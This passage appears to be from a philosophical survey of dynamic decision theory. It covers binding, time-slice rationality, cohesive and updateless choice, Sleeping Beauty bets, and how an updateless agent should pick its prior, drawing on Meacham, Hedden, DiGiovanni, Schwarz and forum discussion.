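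Critics reject the last step. Some argue for taking one box on the grounds that people who do so end up richer. Gibbard and Harper replied that irrational people will do well if a good predictor rewards irrationality. On their view, a rational act can come from an unprofitable disposition, and it can even be rational to make oneself irrational. This position is coherent, but it persuades only people who already accept its view of which act is rational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, complains that the reply shows little more than that CDT is consistent with itself.

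### Binding oneself in advance

We can explain the appeal of the best plan without changing the theory of choice by saying that a rational agent should bind itself to the plan if it can, and may simply be unlucky if it can't. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend this view in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* with a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

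In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her, since one piece never makes the difference between taking finitely many and taking infinitely many. If she is sure that taking it won't affect her later choices, she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have been worth 0, and taking only the first ten would have been worth almost 1.

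If Eve could bind herself to taking the first million pieces and no more, she would. Merely intending to stop there doesn't help, because after a million pieces she will have a good reason to take one more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't bind herself, she is rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. No adviser can do better by refusing a piece. In their view, Eve is expelled because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They also deny that rationality makes demands on a whole sequence of choices beyond its demands on each choice, since people face only one decision at a time.

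Eve learns nothing relevant between her choices, so updating doesn't cause her trouble. Binding can also protect an agent from evidence, as in an example from Arntzenius that Meacham discusses. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win.

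A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7 over the series. A follower of EDT prefers to win $2 on the Red Sox after hearing "you will win", and prefers to lose only $1 on the Red Sox after hearing "you will lose". They therefore always bet on the Red Sox and expect to lose $7, so free and true information costs them $14. If they could commit to a bet before hearing the predictions, they would choose the Yankees.

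Arntzenius and colleagues would not count such losses against a theory if they happen only to agents that can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this principle. An agent that can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice to that agent doesn't excuse its bad advice to one that can't. He agrees that we shouldn't blame a theory for a loss that no theory could avoid without binding. But a theory can recommend whatever agents would have bound themselves to do, and agents who follow it avoid these losses without binding. Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory. Like other forms of updateless choice, it ranks strategies by their expected utility under the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. It has an evidential and a causal version. The agent performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. Unlike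 McClennen's resolute agent, it need not have adopted any plan beforehand.

Meacham gives an example that counts against cohesive decision theory, which he doesn't claim is correct. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. Staying at home seems wiser, and is what she should do under ordinary decision theory. An agent that doubts whether it will carry out the rest of a plan can do badly by carrying out the first step.

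### Are earlier and later selves different decision-makers?

Hedden (2015), in *Time-Slice Rationality*, goes further than Arntzenius and colleagues. He argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between one person at two different times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. The view in his later book consists of two claims, which Lenman quotes in *Reasons without Humans*. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should influence you in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

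The view counts against following old plans, but also against conditionalization, because conditionalization relates later probabilities to earlier ones. Hedden would replace conditionalization with a rule about what to believe given one's present evidence.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, applies this view to updateless choice. When both boxes are transparent, the person who sees the million is, in this view, a different decision-maker from the earlier self who planned to take only that box. The earlier self may bind the later one if it can, but merely intending that the later self take one box doesn't oblige it to, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. The later self already knows what the boxes contain and would gain nothing by leaving the thousand. If the two selves do badly together, neither could have prevented it alone.

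One might object that people carry out intentions all the time. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant has changed since they formed the intention, or the intention itself has changed their incentives. For example, someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it easier to go than to turn back. It is harder to imagine enthusiasm for a plan making someone happier to pass up money.

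Another objection uses Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue you from the desert only if she predicts that you will pay her once you reach the city. Joe Carlsmith observes that you would gladly rig a bomb to blow off your arm if you didn't pay, and suggests that you might as well skip the bomb and pay. DiGiovanni compares this to a driver who demands, once you are safe, that your mother burn $5. Your mother wants you to survive as much as you do, but burning money won't help you now. The comparison leaves out that the driver's decision depended on what you would do, not on what your mother would do. If the driver had rescued you only because she expected your mother to burn the money, it would be less obvious that your mother should refuse.

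In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a bookmaker can lead a thirder who follows EDT into a certain loss by offering her one bet on Sunday and another whenever she wakes. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends this thirder. DiGiovanni argues that if she can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the losing combination, so nobody exploits her. If she can't, then when she wakes she has to decide only about the bet in front of her. She thinks tails is likely enough to make that bet worth taking, and the fact that it completes a losing set doesn't show that she is wrong.

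This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a sure loss is decisive by itself. The bets offered on waking have a negative expected value by Beauty's prior, and the Sunday bet only makes the loss certain. So the sure loss counts against Beauty's later choice only if she should still choose what is best by her prior. DiGiovanni grants that someone may accept that requirement as a basic principle, but sees no reason to care about the way the coin didn't land.

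DiGiovanni also objects to fixing the problem by changing Beauty's beliefs. If followers of EDT must be halfers and followers of CDT must be thirders, someone unsure which theory is right would have to adjust their confidence about a coin to match their confidence in each theory. A commenter compares Beauty to someone who knows two recipes for purple paint, one adding red before blue and the other adding it after, and who adds red both times. DiGiovanni answers that the comparison fails because a theory of belief and a theory of choice aren't two recipes for the same thing. The commenter is right that tails is counted twice when we judge Beauty's bets by the prior, but DiGiovanni rejects that standard.

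### Norms that link beliefs over time

If every rational requirement concerned a single time, none could require an agent to follow an earlier plan. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that some requirements link different times. He argues against the view that people should always proportion their beliefs to their present evidence.

Suppose you spend a week building an exact duplicate of your brain, which will live in a vat and have the same experiences and apparent memories as you. On Monday you are sure you aren't a brain in a vat. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, as you knew you would. Your evidence now seems to fit either brain equally well, so the doctrine implies that you should be only 50 percent confident that you are the original. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident, because nothing unexpected has happened.

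He gives three further reasons. First, you could foresee that becoming unsure would make your beliefs less accurate. Second, you would lose money in a variant where you copy your whole body and surroundings. On Monday you would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school, and on Saturday you would sell it back for $0.60, because you might be a copy that never went. Third, you could manipulate your own beliefs. If you were worried about a lump in your neck, you could arrange for someone to make 100 copies of you whose lumps were all harmless, and then become confident that yours was harmless too.

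Hedden's supporters can ask why your own earlier probabilities should matter more than those of someone equally well informed. Schwarz answers that conditionalization governs how one state of belief turns into the next, and doesn't tell you to look up your old probabilities and adopt a revised version of them. If you watch someone put two apples in an empty box and take one out, you should believe that one apple is left, and he argues that we can't explain this without relating your later beliefs to your earlier ones. He also imagines a creature assembled from one-second segments of different rational people, in random order. We wouldn't recognize this creature as an agent, even though each segment would be coherent.

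These arguments make it hard to dismiss a norm just because it links an agent's earlier and later states, but they don't show that an agent should follow the plan that was best before it learned more. Conditionalization is also a norm of this kind, and an agent that conditionalizes and then maximizes expected utility refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so someone could accept everything Schwarz says about belief and still refuse.

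The case for resolute choice needs a similar norm for plans. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes, against Hedden, that agents should fill in the details of their partial plans. This norm is weaker than the one resolute choice needs, which would require agents to stick to a plan even when new evidence favors something else.

### Would an agent rewrite itself?

Another argument for updateless choice is that an agent that updates would stop doing so if it could. An agent can bind itself to an act only if it knows which act to choose. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes an agent that doesn't want to fix its acts in advance, because its later self will be better at working out what to do. Such an agent has reason to rewrite itself to make updateless choices from then on. If many agents can do this, most later agents will be updateless,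 and the commenter finds it odd that almost every agent would abandon the correct way of choosing.

Skyrms asked a similar question in 1982, which was when a decision rule recommends itself. Meacham explains that a rule recommends itself if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. A rule can fail this test for reasons that don't count against it. For example, someone who expects to forget a fact, or to start caring only about money, may want their later self to follow a different rule. Meacham therefore restricts the test to agents that expect to conditionalize, keep their utilities and follow the rule. EDT still fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and CDT still fails in the story of Eve.

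However, this argument only supports becoming updateless before the evidence arrives, and the dispute was about what to do afterwards. An agent uses its present probabilities to decide whether to rewrite itself, so, as DiGiovanni replies to the commenter, it has reason to become updateless with respect to the prior it has at that moment. If it already knows that Omega's coin landed tails, it has no reason to turn itself into an agent that would have paid.

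The commenter asks how far back an agent should go in choosing a prior. Suppose you resolve today to use today's prior if you ever become convinced of updateless choice. If that happens, you might reflect that at 15 you would have resolved to use the prior you had then, and that you didn't only because you hadn't heard of the idea. You could then act as if you had. DiGiovanni answers that someone who never made the resolution isn't making a mistake by their current standards. Someone who thinks actual resolutions are unnecessary can't give this answer, so they need another reason to prefer one prior to another.

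### Which prior should an updateless agent use?

Meacham suggests using the probabilities an agent ought to have with no evidence, because it seems arbitrary to privilege whichever probabilities it happened to have first. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), supporters of updateless decision theory disagree about how far back an agent should go to find the point of view it plans from. A strong version goes back to before the agent existed, since whoever decided whether to create it may have considered how it would behave. The agent knows nothing about the universe from there, and the post's objection is that it may be stuck with mistaken beliefs forever.

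Part of the reply is that an updateless agent still learns. In the discussion of Soto's post, Yudkowsky writes that such an agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant unless someone punishes it for learning. As long as a plan's value divides into separate terms, this agent acts like one that conditionalizes the same prior, so a poor prior harms both equally, and evidence can correct that prior.

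When predictors respond to the whole plan, however, evidence may not help. No-mega, for example, gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent's earliest prior gave it a 40 percent chance of meeting No-mega and a 60 percent chance of playing Omega's game. A plan to pay is worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970, and a plan to refuse is worth 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000. Later the agent finds strong evidence that No-mega almost certainly doesn't exist. If No-mega would also reward refusing despite this misleading evidence, the plan to refuse is still worth $4,000 by the earliest prior, so the agent refuses. If the agent had instead adopted its prior after finding the evidence, and that prior gave it a 1 percent chance of meeting No-mega, paying would be worth about $4,900 and refusing $100.

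The problem is worse if Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, paying out if the digit is even and asking for $100 if it is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give each possibility a probability of one half, so a plan to pay is again worth $4,950. If the agent then proves that the digit is odd, the case in which it would have received $10,000 turns out to be impossible. In Wei Dai's version of updateless choice, the agent keeps its earlier probabilities for mathematical claims too, so it still pays. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

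The post's alternative is for the agent to follow EDT and choose its commitments using everything it currently knows. Supporters call the result "Son of EDT". It should do well in Newcomb-like problems it anticipated, and it can use any mathematics it has worked out before committing. But an agent that is free to rewrite itself might do so as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing, which brings back the same difficulty. The agent may also end up with a patchwork of commitments instead of a single clear rule for making decisions.

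Soto accepts Yudkowsky's account of learning but thinks it leaves a problem. An updateless agent has to decide from its prior which information its acts should depend on, and no rule for deciding this is best for every prior. This can go wrong in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 10.

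Suppose each driver is 90 percent confident that the other will swerve on seeing a firm commitment to go straight, and expects the other to commit first if it waits. Committing then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, and waiting has an expected value of −1. Both drivers therefore commit at once, without learning anything more about each other, and they crash even though each followed the best plan by its own prior. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to avoid such outcomes. Soto doubts this, because a more capable agent also faces more capable opponents. For example, improving at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself.

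Another commenter proposes that agents should update on what they calculate but not on what they observe. Such an agent would still pay Omega after a coin toss, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replies that philosophers have long doubted whether there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information, and that other agents may not give up the advantage of committing before they have thought things through. The proposal also does worse, judged by the agent's earlier prior, when Omega uses a digit of π, because the agent will refuse to pay once it has calculated the digit. The commenter accepts this and suggests that an agent expecting such a game could arrange a binding commitment beforehand.
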